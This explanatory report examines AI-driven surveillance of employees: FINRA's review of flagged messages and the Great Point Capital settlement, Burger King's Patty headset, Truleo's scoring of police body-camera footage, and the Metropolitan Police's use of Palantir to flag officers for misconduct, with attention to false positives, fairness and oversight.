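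One proposed risk factor is whether earlier reviews raised concerns about an employee's communications. If a reviewer wrongly upholds a flag, the employee could face closer checks on later work, and closer checks tend to produce more findings. Comments on the proposal closed in September. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that firms welcomed it but wanted more clarity on AI.

FINRA is warier of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. In its 2027 report, published on December 7, it warned that agents can exceed their intended scope and that difficulty auditing them may add to the risks, according to Almazora. It suggested safeguards including detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. An agent that closed flags on its own would fit poorly with a rule that requires a principal to review messages. FINRA has not written a separate rule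 for such agents, and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, its post about how firms use them, states that it creates no new requirements.

### The 130 emails at Great Point Capital

A settlement from April 2026 shows that a firm can lack effective review even when its software raises correct flags and staff look at them. Great Point Capital, a Chicago brokerage firm, employed a representative who sent retail customers over a thousand misleading or exaggerated emails about private placements (investments sold outside the public markets). According to FINRA, many of the emails gave customers no factual basis for judging the claims and left out the risks. In dozens of them, he falsely called himself an investment banker.

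FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* reports that the firm's email system flagged 130 of these messages. The article doesn't name the firm, but it gives the same facts and fine. The software therefore caught fewer than 13% of the misleading emails, but that was still ample warning. Supervisory staff marked all 130 as compliant and escalated none. The firm acted only after a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation, and it then let the representative resign.

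The reviewers cleared every flagged email, so it made no difference whether keywords or a trained model raised the flags. Counting dismissed flags would not have exposed the problem, because a 100% dismissal rate can look like careful review when breaches are rare. To find it, someone had to reread a sample of the cleared emails and check whether the claims in them were true.

Great Point handled its trading alerts no better. It used a vendor's software to look for spoofing, which is placing orders without intending to complete them in order to mislead others about demand. FindKnowDo explains that the firm's settings excluded any suspect order placed more than a minute before the trade it might have been meant to influence. Junior compliance staff reviewed the remaining alerts without written guidance on what to evaluate or when to escalate, and no supervisor checked their decisions to close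 alerts.

FINRA censured Great Point, and the fines totaled $250,000, including $100,000 to a stock exchange. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. A senior manager also had to certify within 90 days that the firm had fixed the problems. That requirement addresses the right failure, because the firm already had software and reviewers but nobody responsible for the quality of the reviews.

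### Who counts the wrong flags

FINRA usually learns of a missed breach because a customer loses money or an examiner finds the evidence. It also fined J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25 million on the day of the Great Point settlement, partly because the firm had failed to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers. The firm has paid over $55 million to customers who complained, according to FINRA. An employee whom the software wrongly flags has no comparable way to tell FINRA about the error, and Rule 3110 doesn't require firms to report how many of their flags were wrong.

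This pushes firms to flag more messages. FINRA criticised Great Point for narrow settings and Wilson-Davis for a small sample. Behavox, which profits from selling surveillance software, draws the same lesson from another case. Its *Your System is Not Enough* reports FINRA's suggestion that reviews be "comprehensive enough to yield a meaningful sample" of flagged messages.

FINRA penalises firms that don't add enough reviewers as the number of flags grows. It fined Raymond James $2 million for failings that included giving too few people and resources to the team reviewing flagged emails as the number of those emails increased. The DI Wire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for “Flawed” Email Surveillance* says at least 16 email threads contained evidence that could have exposed a representative's fraudulent sales of about $1 million in notes. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade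 Surveillance Failures* describes another firm that left over 10,000 trading alerts unreviewed and at times made one employee responsible for them all.

A firm under both pressures can hire reviewers, buy software that raises fewer wrong flags, or close flags faster. Closing flags hastily spares innocent employees as well as guilty ones, so a large number of flags doesn't necessarily lead to much wrongful discipline. An unsure reviewer is a greater danger to an innocent employee. None of these firms paid a penalty for escalating too much, and a reviewer who remembers the Great Point case has good reason to escalate a doubtful email. If the investigation ends in dismissal, it can affect the employee's later job applications, because a firm hiring someone who has worked in the industry must check the applicant's latest Form U5, the notice that the previous firm filed when the employee left.

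Firms have their own reason to count false positives. FindKnowDo's *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading* advises them to run their trading surveillance with different settings and document how the number of false positives changes, which would make it harder for FINRA to second-guess their choices. A firm could do the same for staff messages. But it would keep the count in its own files to defend its threshold, and the people it had wrongly flagged might never know they were counted.

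Rule 3110 already requires firms with investment banking business to report to FINRA every quarter on each internal investigation they opened into suspected insider trading or market manipulation, including how any completed investigation ended. FINRA can therefore see how many of these investigations cleared the people involved, but not how many alerts the firm dismissed without opening an investigation. A similar report on message surveillance, with the number of employees flagged, investigated and cleared, would give FINRA a reason to ask about wrong flags as well as missed breaches.

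## Scoring how staff speak to customers and the public

Brokerage supervisors mostly review writing, but staff at a drive-through window or a traffic stop do much of their work by talking. A manager once had to stand nearby or wait for a complaint to know how a conversation went. Speech recognition now turns these conversations into text, which software can search and classify much as it does email. Employers often say the purpose is coaching, meaning feedback that helps an employee improve and carries no penalty, but the same record can also serve as evidence at a disciplinary hearing.

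### Burger King's headset assistant

In February 2026 Burger King was testing headsets with an AI voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes mostly practical uses. Staff can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and it alerts the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. The system switches on when a customer pulls in and off when the exchange ends, according to *Burger King using AI to listen to employees' conversations* (Deseret News, 2026), so it should miss what staff say to each other between cars.

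Software can easily count words in a transcript, but the count is a poor measure of friendliness. Someone who barks "please pull forward" scores higher than someone who greets a regular with "Hi Joe, the usual?" A noisy kitchen or an unfamiliar accent could also make the software miss words that employees did say. Burger King calls the words "one of many signals". In an NBC interview quoted in NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*, the company's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, said that picking keywords was one way to work out how to define friendliness.

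The company says Patty is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". The Jerusalem Post reports that the friendliness figure describes a location. But *Burger King Pilots 'Patty' AI in Employee Headsets to Coach Service*, a Particle.news digest of other outlets' coverage, reports that managers can also ask for it by shift.

QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main into AI at chains including Burger King, Domino's and Papa Johns. According to the article, some of the systems produce individual scores and rankings that can affect scheduling, discipline and job security. The article doesn't attribute those scores to Patty, so it doesn't contradict Burger King.

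Roux called Patty a coaching tool "to help you as an employee become more hospitable", which is harder to reconcile with a store-level tool. A manager can't tell from a restaurant's average which employee needs help. Unless everyone gets the same advice, the manager or the software needs information about how the individual employee speaks.

The Jerusalem Post reported that Burger King planned to expand Patty to 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026. In late November, QSR Web still grouped the chain with brands that use or test monitoring technology, but didn't say how many restaurants had it.

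### How a shift's average becomes a worker's score

A manager can learn little about any one employee from a whole restaurant's score for a month, but can learn a lot from the score for a single shift by checking the roster. If one person took all the drive-through orders on Tuesday evening, the score for that evening is theirs.

Even when employees share the work, their combined scores can reveal how each one performs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work the drive-through in pairs, each pair splits the orders equally, and the score is the percentage of orders in which the employee says "thank you". Ana and Ben's shift scores 80, Ana and Cal's scores 70, and Ben and Cal's scores 60. If each employee behaves the same way on every shift, their individual scores must be 90 for Ana, 70 for Ben and 50 for Cal.

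In practice, Cal might have worked the lunch rush both times, when nobody has time for pleasantries, or handled most of the orders with a faulty headset. A manager who does the sum in their head probably won't correct for any of this. Cal is worse off than if the software had scored him openly, because he has no record to inspect or dispute and may notice only that he gets fewer hours.

Burger King could prevent most of this by showing managers only monthly figures, and only for restaurants where several people took orders. Managers would still see what the company calls "service patterns". But an employer can later remove such a limit, as Barclays did with its desk-monitoring software.

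### How Truleo rates police officers

Truleo, a company in Chicago, sells software that analyses recordings from police body cameras and rates individual officers. The software starts from what officers say, whereas the Metropolitan Police's data-matching system works on records about them. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that departments can often review less than 5% of their footage.

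The software transcribes the audio and separates the officer's words from everyone else's. To do this, the police department in Aurora, Colorado, planned to take a "voice print" of each officer, according to Denver7's *Aurora PD to implement new AI review of body camera video*. If the software confuses the voices, an officer could be blamed for a suspect's insult.

Truleo then classifies the officer's language at one of three levels. Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina, a former police officer who has run trials of the software, explains them in *Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, an episode of the podcast Police In-Service Training. Language is substandard if the officer swears at or insults members of the public. It is highly professional if the officer gives at least 25 words of explanation before an action such as writing a ticket or frisking someone. Everything else is standard.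 Motorcycle officers did well in the pilot because they recite the same full explanation at every stop. An officer who says "You were speeding, have you got your licence?" in a kind voice would rate only as standard.

Truleo also puts a "risk" label on recordings that contain certain words, including "dead", according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023). Officers can hardly avoid that word at a fatal crash, so a department that treated every such label as possible misconduct would get many false positives.

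Sources disagree on whether the software considers officers' tone. Mike Solan, president of Seattle's police union, complained to GeekWire that it flagged sarcasm and voice inflection. Adams says it doesn't really pick up tone. A Denver Post article, *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024), says the same and adds that the software doesn't consider the use of force either. An officer who explained an arrest at length but used far too much force could therefore still be rated highly professional.

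Analysing the images as well wouldn't reliably close this gap. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes research in which models failed in a quarter of cases to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

Truleo emails congratulations to officers who score well and alerts supervisors to unprofessional incidents. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes how Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, California, looks up individual stops and reads the software's summaries. One summary included praise for an officer who quickly explained the reason for a stop. Joshi especially values recordings in which a member of the public swears and the officer stays polite, because supervisors might otherwise never learn of these encounters. He says he sends out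 a lot of praise.

Truleo also measures officers' behaviour over time, according to White, and GeekWire reported that police in Atwater, another Californian city, have used its data to create performance metrics. An officer who has never received a formal warning may therefore have a long record of scores.

### Trials of the software

Adams and his colleagues McLean and Alpert ran randomised trials in two large agencies to test whether feedback from Truleo changes how officers behave. The first trial, in Aurora, studied 220 officers from July to December 2023. A control group received no feedback. Officers in a second group could look up their own ratings, and those in a third heard about theirs from supervisors.

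The Denver Post obtained a preliminary summary of the results, which drew on 124,443 videos from Aurora. Unprofessional incidents fell from earlier rates by 48% in the group that reviewed itself and by 67% in the group that heard from supervisors. At the other agency, the sheriff's department in Richland County, South Carolina, highly professional behaviour increased by 82% among 180 officers over six months.

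It's unclear from the summary whether Aurora's control group changed too, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Suppose all three groups started at the same rate and unprofessional incidents among the control officers fell by 30%, perhaps because the department was already under pressure to reform. The supervisor group would then have finished 53% below the control group, and the self-review group only 26% below it.

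The published paper, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the findings "mixed but positive". Substandard language fell significantly in Aurora, which was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. In Richland, which had no such oversight, highly professional encounters became more frequent.

A trial in two smaller Arizona departments, with just under 100 officers between them, gave weaker results. White and his colleague Aili Malm led the research, funded by Arnold Ventures, which has also supported Truleo. According to *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, officers who had the software for six months were more likely to earn the top rating, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, Apache Junction. When the researchers pooled the two departments,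 whether the result was significant depended on how they corrected for testing many outcomes at once.

The force result is still valuable because Truleo doesn't produce that measure. Truleo's software does rate professionalism, and officers soon learned what earned a good rating. Some told Adams's team that they were deliberately playing by the software's rules, and White found officers "acutely aware" of what to say to get a congratulatory email. This may not matter much for coaching, since a driver who gets a fuller explanation benefits whatever the officer's motive. But it would be unfair to count the scores in a disciplinary case, because two officers who treat the public equally well can get different scores if only one has learned what the software rewards.

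Adams says the aim of the trials was to see whether feedback changes behaviour, rather than to evaluate the measure or catch officers' mistakes for internal affairs. The trials therefore give some support to coaching with Truleo, but they don't establish how often a flag for unprofessional language is correct.

Mistakes in classifying speech do less harm when researchers use the results to study a whole department. Jennifer Eberhardt's team at Stanford used AI to analyse recordings of nearly 600 traffic stops by Oakland police. A model could predict from roughly the first 45 words an officer spoke whether the driver would end up handcuffed, searched or arrested. Stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. A department can use that finding to train all its officers without identifying the ones who gave the orders.

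In the Research Center for Group Dynamics' *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?*, models distinguished New York police stops that legally require reasonable suspicion from lower-level encounters with about 72% to 91% accuracy. The researchers proposed using the models to help oversight teams choose which footage to watch first. At 72% accuracy, the models would misclassify 28 of every 100 encounters. An oversight team can correct those errors when it watches the footage, but unchecked errors in an officer's file would do real damage.

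### Why three departments stopped using Truleo

According to Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, Seattle's police department hired Truleo in 2021 and later renewed the contract for two years at $400,000. The department cancelled it in February 2023, just after Solan learned of the software and complained to the chief that the department was spying on its officers. He told GeekWire that the city had never bargained with the union over the software and that using it broke their collective agreement. The department said it cancelled because of reactions to news coverage, which had also raised concerns about civilians' privacy. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, said he was told that the union had reacted badly.

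The cancellation looked worse that September, when the department released a recording from the body camera of the union's vice-president. Less than two weeks before Solan learned of the software, the vice-president had laughed on the phone with him about the death of Jaahnavi Kandula, a graduate student struck by a police car. The recording includes the word "dead", so Truleo might have flagged it. But Open Vallejo also reports that the vice-president didn't know his camera had recorded the call, which makes it less likely that the union was trying to hide the recording. A department employee found it anyway, during routine work.

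That recording would have been hard for any investigator to interpret, because it captures only one side of the call. The vice-president told the city's police oversight office that he was mocking the lawyers who would argue over compensation for her death, and a transcript can't show whether that is true.

In Vallejo, California, the police union sent the chief a grievance and a cease-and-desist notice in January 2022, objecting that the city had introduced Truleo's body camera analysis software unilaterally. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) describes an October 2022 email in which a Truleo representative advised the deputy chief, Jason Ta, to check flagged incidents that supervisors had not yet reviewed. Ta became interim chief within a week and cancelled the contract a month later. A Truleo employee claimed he did so because the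 software had begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour. That may be true, but losing the contract gave the company a motive to say so.

Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract end in March 2024, and a city spokesman cited inaccurate transcripts as the reason. The interim chief who had introduced the software, a former adviser to Truleo, had left in January. The software derives its ratings from the transcripts, so if the transcripts were often wrong, the trial's ratings were less reliable too.

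Tassone believes Vallejo and Seattle went wrong by not meeting with their unions to explain how the software could help with coaching. Solan said he wasn't against the technology but wanted to negotiate its use, especially if the department tied it to discipline. Explaining the benefits wouldn't have met that demand, because the department could still have changed its mind about how to use the software.

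### What keeps coaching out of a disciplinary file

Burger King's public safeguard is a company statement. The statement may be sincere, but franchisees run many of the restaurants and employ their staff, so the company is often not the employer who would issue a warning. A franchise agreement could require owners to use Patty only for coaching, but staff would still need a way to find out about a breach and complain.

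A union contract is stronger because employees can enforce it through a grievance. It could, for example, bar the employer from opening an investigation based on a rating or including the rating in a disciplinary file. Few US fast-food workers have a union to negotiate such a term.

Limiting who sees the ratings may protect employees better than limiting what managers may do with them. A supervisor who has read an alert can't forget it and may look harder for other faults. In Aurora's trial, one group of officers looked up their own ratings without feedback from a supervisor. Their unprofessional incidents fell by 48%, compared with 67% when supervisors were involved. If the control group changed little, private feedback achieved about 70% of the improvement seen with supervisors. An employer who only wants to coach staff could start by showing ratings only to the employees they describe.

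Deleting old scores helps less than it seems to, because the recording usually remains and a manager can have it scored again. Adams points out that police footage is also a public record, so people outside the department may analyse it, whatever a chief has promised about coaching. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) describes a criminal case in Wisconsin in which defence lawyers asked for footage and received 40 hours of it. With the help of AI, they found evidence and used it in a motion to dismiss that alleged bad faith by the police.

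*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, argues that the public should own body-camera footage as "civic data", so that researchers and oversight bodies can use it too. Police officers can arrest people and use force on them, so the public has a much stronger claim to know how they speak than to know whether a cashier said "please". A strict coaching-only rule would also require a supervisor to ignore a recording of an officer threatening someone.

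Any agreement for police therefore needs an exception for serious misconduct, narrow enough that the rule still applies in most cases. The department and the union could list the conduct it covers, such as threats or racial abuse, before the software goes live. If supervisors decide what is serious only after reading the flags, an officer they already dislike could face an investigation for swearing while a colleague gets coaching for the same words.

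## The Metropolitan Police's use of Palantir software on its own officers

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) flags its own officers using software from Palantir, a US data analytics company. The software combines records such as sickness leave, overtime and entries to police buildings, and can flag an officer even when no single record looks suspicious. During one week in April 2026, the Met used it to help pick out about 150 officers for arrest, investigation or misconduct assessment, and about 530 others who received a written notice.

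The Met had strong reasons to look for warning signs among its officers. Wayne Couzens was a serving Met officer when he murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, and the Casey Review, an inquiry into the force's standards and culture, found that the Met had missed warning signs about its own people. In 2025 a BBC documentary exposed further serious failings. The Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, responded by promising to use data to spot problematic behaviour, according to a letter from the deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*. Jukes adds that the Met had already failed several times to link its workforce records.

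Palantir's contract began in October 2025 and was meant to last three months. The Met confirmed the pilot in February 2026, as reported in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's contract notice, *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026), appeared the same day. One aim of the pilot was to see whether the tool could identify patterns, automate some analysis and "support officer-led decisions".

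### Ninety data sources and a risk score

Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* draws on the force's data protection impact assessment, a document setting out the risks of using personal data and how to limit them. The Met planned about 90 measures from 90 data sources, covering more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones. The sources include Centurion, a system for public complaints, conduct allegations and staff grievances. Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* adds expenses and building access. According to Police Professional, the software also checks whether an officer has opened files unrelated to their cases, had a change in financial circumstances or attracted many public complaints, even if none were upheld.

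Police Professional reports that the software gives each officer a risk score and flags anyone above a set threshold to the Directorate of Professional Standards, which investigates misconduct. The Metropolitan Police doesn't mention a score in its April statement. It says automation supports analysis "rather than replacing professional judgement", and gives the example of an officer who has declared a second job and rarely comes to work. Professional standards staff can then look into whether the officer is following the rules.

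These accounts are compatible, since investigators could use a score to choose whom to look at and then judge for themselves what it means. But a pattern is much easier to check than a score. If an investigator sees the second job and the missing attendance, both the investigator and the officer know what needs explaining. A score of 82 that combines sick leave, complaints and a new loan is little help to either of them unless the system also shows how it calculated the number. Neither account specifies the threshold, the weight of each factor or which of the April cases began with a score. Some may not have needed one, because software can compare attendance with a written rule directly.

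The Met's impact assessment listed profiling and automated decision-making among the project's features. That is harder to reconcile with its public statement, though the Met may have been cautious in filling out a screening form.

In one example in Jukes's letter, AI analysis of a work phone, combined with building-access data, "confirmed" that inappropriate images involved a colleague, "establishing an inappropriate relationship". Access data can show that two people were in the same building at the same time, which may help to identify someone in a picture, but it can't show what their relationship was. Jukes credits the analysis with establishing the relationship and doesn't mention an investigator, though one may well have drawn that conclusion from the images and other evidence.

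### Sickness and overtime as warning signs

The Met told Police Professional that evidence suggested a correlation between high levels of sickness, absence or overtime and failings in standards, culture and behaviour. It didn't cite the evidence. Even if the correlation is real, it may be little use for identifying individuals.

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 staff have committed serious misconduct, and that 30% of them have high sickness levels, compared with 10% of everyone else. Even with this strong correlation, a system that flagged high sickness would identify 150 of the 500 along with 4,950 innocent people, so only about 3% of those flagged would have committed serious misconduct. If the system also required high overtime, and overtime followed the same percentages independently of sickness, that share would rise to about 8%, but the system would find only 45 of the 500. In practice the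 two are unlikely to be independent, because working too many hours may make someone ill. Requiring both would then flag a larger number of exhausted people than the calculation suggests.

*Watched, not led* (Matthews, 2026) lists other innocent explanations. Sick leave may follow trauma, a change in finances may follow a divorce, and officers who do proactive work in high-risk areas may attract more complaints. Matthews sits on the national board of the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, but he accepts that combining scattered records could reveal dangerous officers whom the force would otherwise miss.

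The way the force handled past cases could also distort the correlation. Police Professional's *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told* (2026) describes a report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The Met's own 2023 analysis found that it referred Black and ethnic minority officers and staff to professional standards at a higher rate than their colleagues. If the evidence for a warning sign comes from past referrals, it partly reflects whom managers chose to refer.

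The Met says the tool can also identify people who need support. The same record of absences could lead to an offer of counselling or to an investigation, depending on who receives the flag. Matthews worries that officers who expect to be treated with suspicion will hide illness or stress, and recommends carefully separating welfare data from misconduct data. The Met could, for example, send flags based on sickness to a welfare team that doesn't pass them to investigators.

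### The week of targeted activity in April

In late April the Metropolitan Police published figures from a week in which its Professionalism Directorate used Palantir's software and other tools to look for breaches.

| Suspected breach | Arrests, investigations and assessments | Prevention notices |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including fraud and sexual assault | Two arrests; two other officers suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct | None reported |
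| Abuse of the rostering system for money or personal gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct | About 500 |
| Breach of the office attendance policy | 42 senior leaders under assessment for misconduct | None reported |
| Undeclared Freemasonry | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct | 30 |

Later reports, including The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir AI* (2026), put the number of arrests at three. Feldman gives different totals, with 615 warning notices, 598 of them about the rostering system. The 598 is the sum of the force's figures of 98 and 500, so it probably counts officers under assessment as if they had received notices.

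If nobody appears in the table twice, the Met took action over 686 people, and for about 77% of them the immediate result was a prevention notice rather than an investigation.

The case of the 42 senior leaders is the best argument for the system. A constable may be reluctant to report a chief superintendent who is rarely in the office, but a door log records both in the same way. Rowley has said the pilot moved the force from relying mainly on complaints to looking for patterns itself, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026).

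The policy requires operational officers to spend 80–100% of their working time in the office, and the force says some of the 42 fell below 40%. A door log can't distinguish a day at home from a day in court or at City Hall, but outside meetings would have to fill at least two days in every five to explain the gap, and an investigator could check that against a diary. Feldman writes that the leaders falsely claimed to be working on site. This goes further than the force's allegation of serious non-compliance, because someone can break an attendance rule openly, with a manager's knowledge.

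The rostering cases are harder to judge. Jukes says the pilot uncovered 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation", so the force itself doesn't treat an anomaly as misconduct. He doesn't explain whether an anomaly is an officer, a shift or a single change to the system, so the 7,000 can't be compared with the 598 officers. The force also makes many roster changes itself. Matthews cites practitioners' accounts of about 20,000 cancelled rest days a month. Software that looks for unusual changes is therefore likely to flag many innocent ones.

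### What a prevention notice does

In its statement, the Metropolitan Police doesn't define a prevention notice, say who issues one or explain how an officer can contest it. It describes the notices as part of the Professionalism Directorate's work, so that directorate probably issues them. Feldman calls them warning notices, and an officer who received one described it to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley as a warning (*New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence*, 2026).

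A formal investigation gives officers more protection. The Acas code covers employees, but police officers hold a public office and have their own disciplinary rules. Under *The Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020*, investigators must normally send the officer a written notice as soon as reasonably practicable after their appointment. The notice must identify the conduct, explain how it allegedly fell below the standards of professional behaviour, name the investigator and give the result of the assessment of the case's seriousness.

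The Met counts officers given prevention notices separately from those under assessment or investigation, which suggests that a notice doesn't open a formal case. That spares the recipient months of worry, but it may also mean that nobody ever decides whether the suspicion was right. Unlike an officer under investigation, the recipient may have no procedure that could clear them.

How much the notice matters depends on whether the force keeps it. If it only reminds officers of the rules and the force then discards it, they have little to contest. If it stays on file, and a manager sees it when the officer applies for promotion or when the software next flags them, it is effectively a disciplinary consequence. The Met could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the standard wording, how long it keeps the notices and how officers can have one withdrawn.

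The officer who spoke to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley had received a notice for changing working days on the rostering system. One was the officer's birthday. The officer had booked it as leave, then cancelled the leave to sit a work-related exam. The officer said a basic investigation would have established this quickly. The account is anonymous and one-sided, so it can't show how common such mistakes were. But this one is plausible, because a roster can record that someone cancelled leave without recording why.

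A short message to each officer asking about the dates would probably have caught many errors of this kind. Spending an hour checking each of the 530 notices would have taken about 14 people one working week. The Met told The Independent that using AI did not stop "further fact finding" in any case. This leaves open whether the fact-finding came before the notice or only after an officer objected.

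### "Suspected but uncorroborated" Freemasonry

Met officers must tell the force if they are Freemasons, members of a fraternal society that meets in lodges. The force has evidence that some have not declared their membership. It put 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct and sent prevention notices to another 30 whose undeclared membership it called "suspected but uncorroborated".

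Jukes's letter gives some idea of where the suspicions came from. He mentions officers who used Met devices for activity associated with an organisation they should have declared. An officer might receive emails from a lodge because they belong to it, because their father does, or because they hired its hall for a wedding. Such emails are evidence of contact with a lodge, but they don't establish membership on their own.

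By its own description, the force had not established that these 30 officers had broken the policy. Whether it still imposed a consequence depends partly on the wording of the notice. A general reminder to declare any membership would be harmless, and the force could send it to everyone. But an officer would reasonably take this notice as a warning, because the Met chose these 30 on suspicion and announced the notices among the results of a crackdown on misconduct. On the available evidence, the flags led to a mild consequence for the officers without a finding that they had broken the policy, much as automatic coaching can in Aware's software.

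The notice is especially awkward for officers who aren't Freemasons, because they can't comply by declaring their membership, as a Freemason could, and would find it difficult to prove that they don't belong. The suspicion could remain indefinitely unless someone at the Met investigates and withdraws it.

### The Federation's objection and the force's reply

In February the Police Federation called the Met's approach "automated suspicion" and warned that opaque or untested tools might misread heavy workloads, sickness and overtime as signs of wrongdoing. Its London branch, the Metropolitan Police Federation, represents more than 30,000 officers. After the April announcement, the branch's *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers* said it would consider legal action over officers' right to a private life, and advised members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices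 off duty.

The branch had known for several weeks that the Met would upgrade its "lawful business monitoring", the software that monitors work devices, but it says the force never mentioned Palantir's AI. It also alleges that the system tracks officers' locations around the clock, and fears that someone could use this data to question overtime or sickness claims without establishing the context.

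Jukes told a London Assembly committee in May that officers were not under any "additional surveillance in the workplace", according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. The force says it only brings together data it already lawfully holds. That may be accurate, but combining the data still puts officers under a new form of scrutiny, because the Met can learn more about them from the same records. A phone's location and an overtime claim reveal little in separate systems, but together they can suggest that an officer was at home during a shift they claimed to have worked.

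In response to the complaint about "automated suspicion", the Met said that automation "does not replace further fact-finding and professional judgement" by the officers who handle individual cases. Rowley added that joining up the data lets the force act faster, more fairly and more consistently. This reply is about who decides cases, but the Federation's complaint is mainly about how people come under suspicion. The software could generate the suspicion while a conscientious investigator still decided every case. Matthews asks for something close to this arrangement when he writes that flags should "trigger curiosity, not conclusions". The 30 Freemasonry notices are hard to defend by that standard because the force acted while its evidence was incomplete.

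### What the impact assessment shows

The Met completed the first version of its impact assessment on November 3, 2025, about three weeks after the contract began. Computer Weekly obtained a later, 34-page version in June 2026. The project team answered "Considered and not required" to a question about whether it planned to consult the people whose data it would process.

On March 31, 2026, the force's data protection officer, who advises on compliance with privacy law, recommended that the Met be more open with staff by giving them a document explaining the project's purpose and scope, along with answers to likely questions. The officer also pointed out that the Met had collected the data for other purposes and would have to tell staff about the change and its lawful basis. By then, Palantir's platform had been receiving the data for more than three months.

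Feldman reports that the week of activity took place without officers' knowledge. A general announcement that the force was combining sickness, roster and access records wouldn't have revealed whom it suspected, though corruption inquiries sometimes need secrecy because a suspect who learns of one may delete evidence. An announcement might also have persuaded some officers to stop abusing the roster. One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that staff did get a message on the force's intranet, but that it was "very harshly written" and gave no reassurance about spying. The Public and Commercial Services union told them the Met had informally said it intended to monitor the union's members too, without any formal consultation.

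When the Met wrote the assessment, automated access controls were only partly in place, and the project did not yet have a log of who looked at which records. An officer who suspected that a colleague had browsed their health data might therefore have been unable to prove it, even though misuse of police systems was among the offences the Met was using the platform to find.

The senior official responsible for the pilot acknowledged that the Met hadn't tested the software in the usual way, on a separate system before live use. The official accepted testing "in situ" as a balance between speed and safeguards. On March 12 the project team noted that a basic version still wasn't ready for testing. The Met announced its results about six weeks later, so it had little time to measure how often the flags were wrong before acting on them.

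The amount of data was also a problem. The team wrote that it was sharing additional data with Palantir to support "more holistic views". But in the assessment's proportionality test, which weighs an intrusion against its purpose, the Met accepted that it could not justify transferring all its data unless it could show why it needed each category. Rosters are plainly relevant to roster abuse, but the case for including health records is weaker, especially if it rests on the correlation with sickness.

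Outside scrutiny was limited. The Met paid £489,999 for the pilot, just under the £500,000 at which it needs approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees it. According to Jukes's timeline, the Met briefed MOPAC on the pilot in March but shared a redacted impact assessment only on April 28, after MOPAC had requested it and the Met had announced the April results. Asked in Parliament which categories of data Palantir had received, the minister said that the Home Office doesn't review forces' impact assessments and didn't hold the information (Jones, 2026, *Metropolitan Police*).

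### The blocked contract and the extended pilot

The Met also wanted a much larger agreement with Palantir, worth about £25 million a year for two years. It would have included the tool for finding misconduct and software to automate intelligence work and administration. On May 21 the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve it. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) said the force had not sought its approval for the procurement strategy, a "clear and serious breach" of the required procedure, and had not adequately tested the market for other suppliers. The London Assembly (2026) noted that the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, also objected to spending public money on firms that "act contrary to London's values".

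Jukes disputed the breach in his letter of June 12. He wrote that the Met had consulted MOPAC for two months, and had assessed suppliers and found only one that could meet its needs. He noted that MOPAC hadn't mentioned data protection in its refusal, and presumed it was satisfied on that point. The dispute was about purchasing rules and Palantir's reputation, and didn't depend on whether the flags were accurate or whether the Met had treated flagged officers fairly.

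The screening of officers continued despite the refusal. In June, MOPAC agreed to Jukes's request to keep the misconduct tool for another 12 months while the force runs an open competition for a long-term supplier. The pilot, which was planned for three months, could now last until mid-2027.

Palantir is suing the Mayor's office over the blocked contract. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the London Assembly's police committee on December 2 that the pilot was still running. At the same meeting, Anna Cardoso of the campaign group Liberty said that freedom of information requests weren't revealing enough about how the police use AI.

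### The removal of James Deller

In October the Met removed James Deller, who led its volunteer officers, the Special Constabulary. Hits Radio reports that investigators uncovered his conduct during the week-long operation, using lawful business monitoring and Palantir's software. He had received intimate images of a woman on his personal phone through a WhatsApp feature that makes pictures disappear after one viewing. In July and August 2025 he photographed them with his police phone, sent the copies to his personal phone and deleted them from the police phone.

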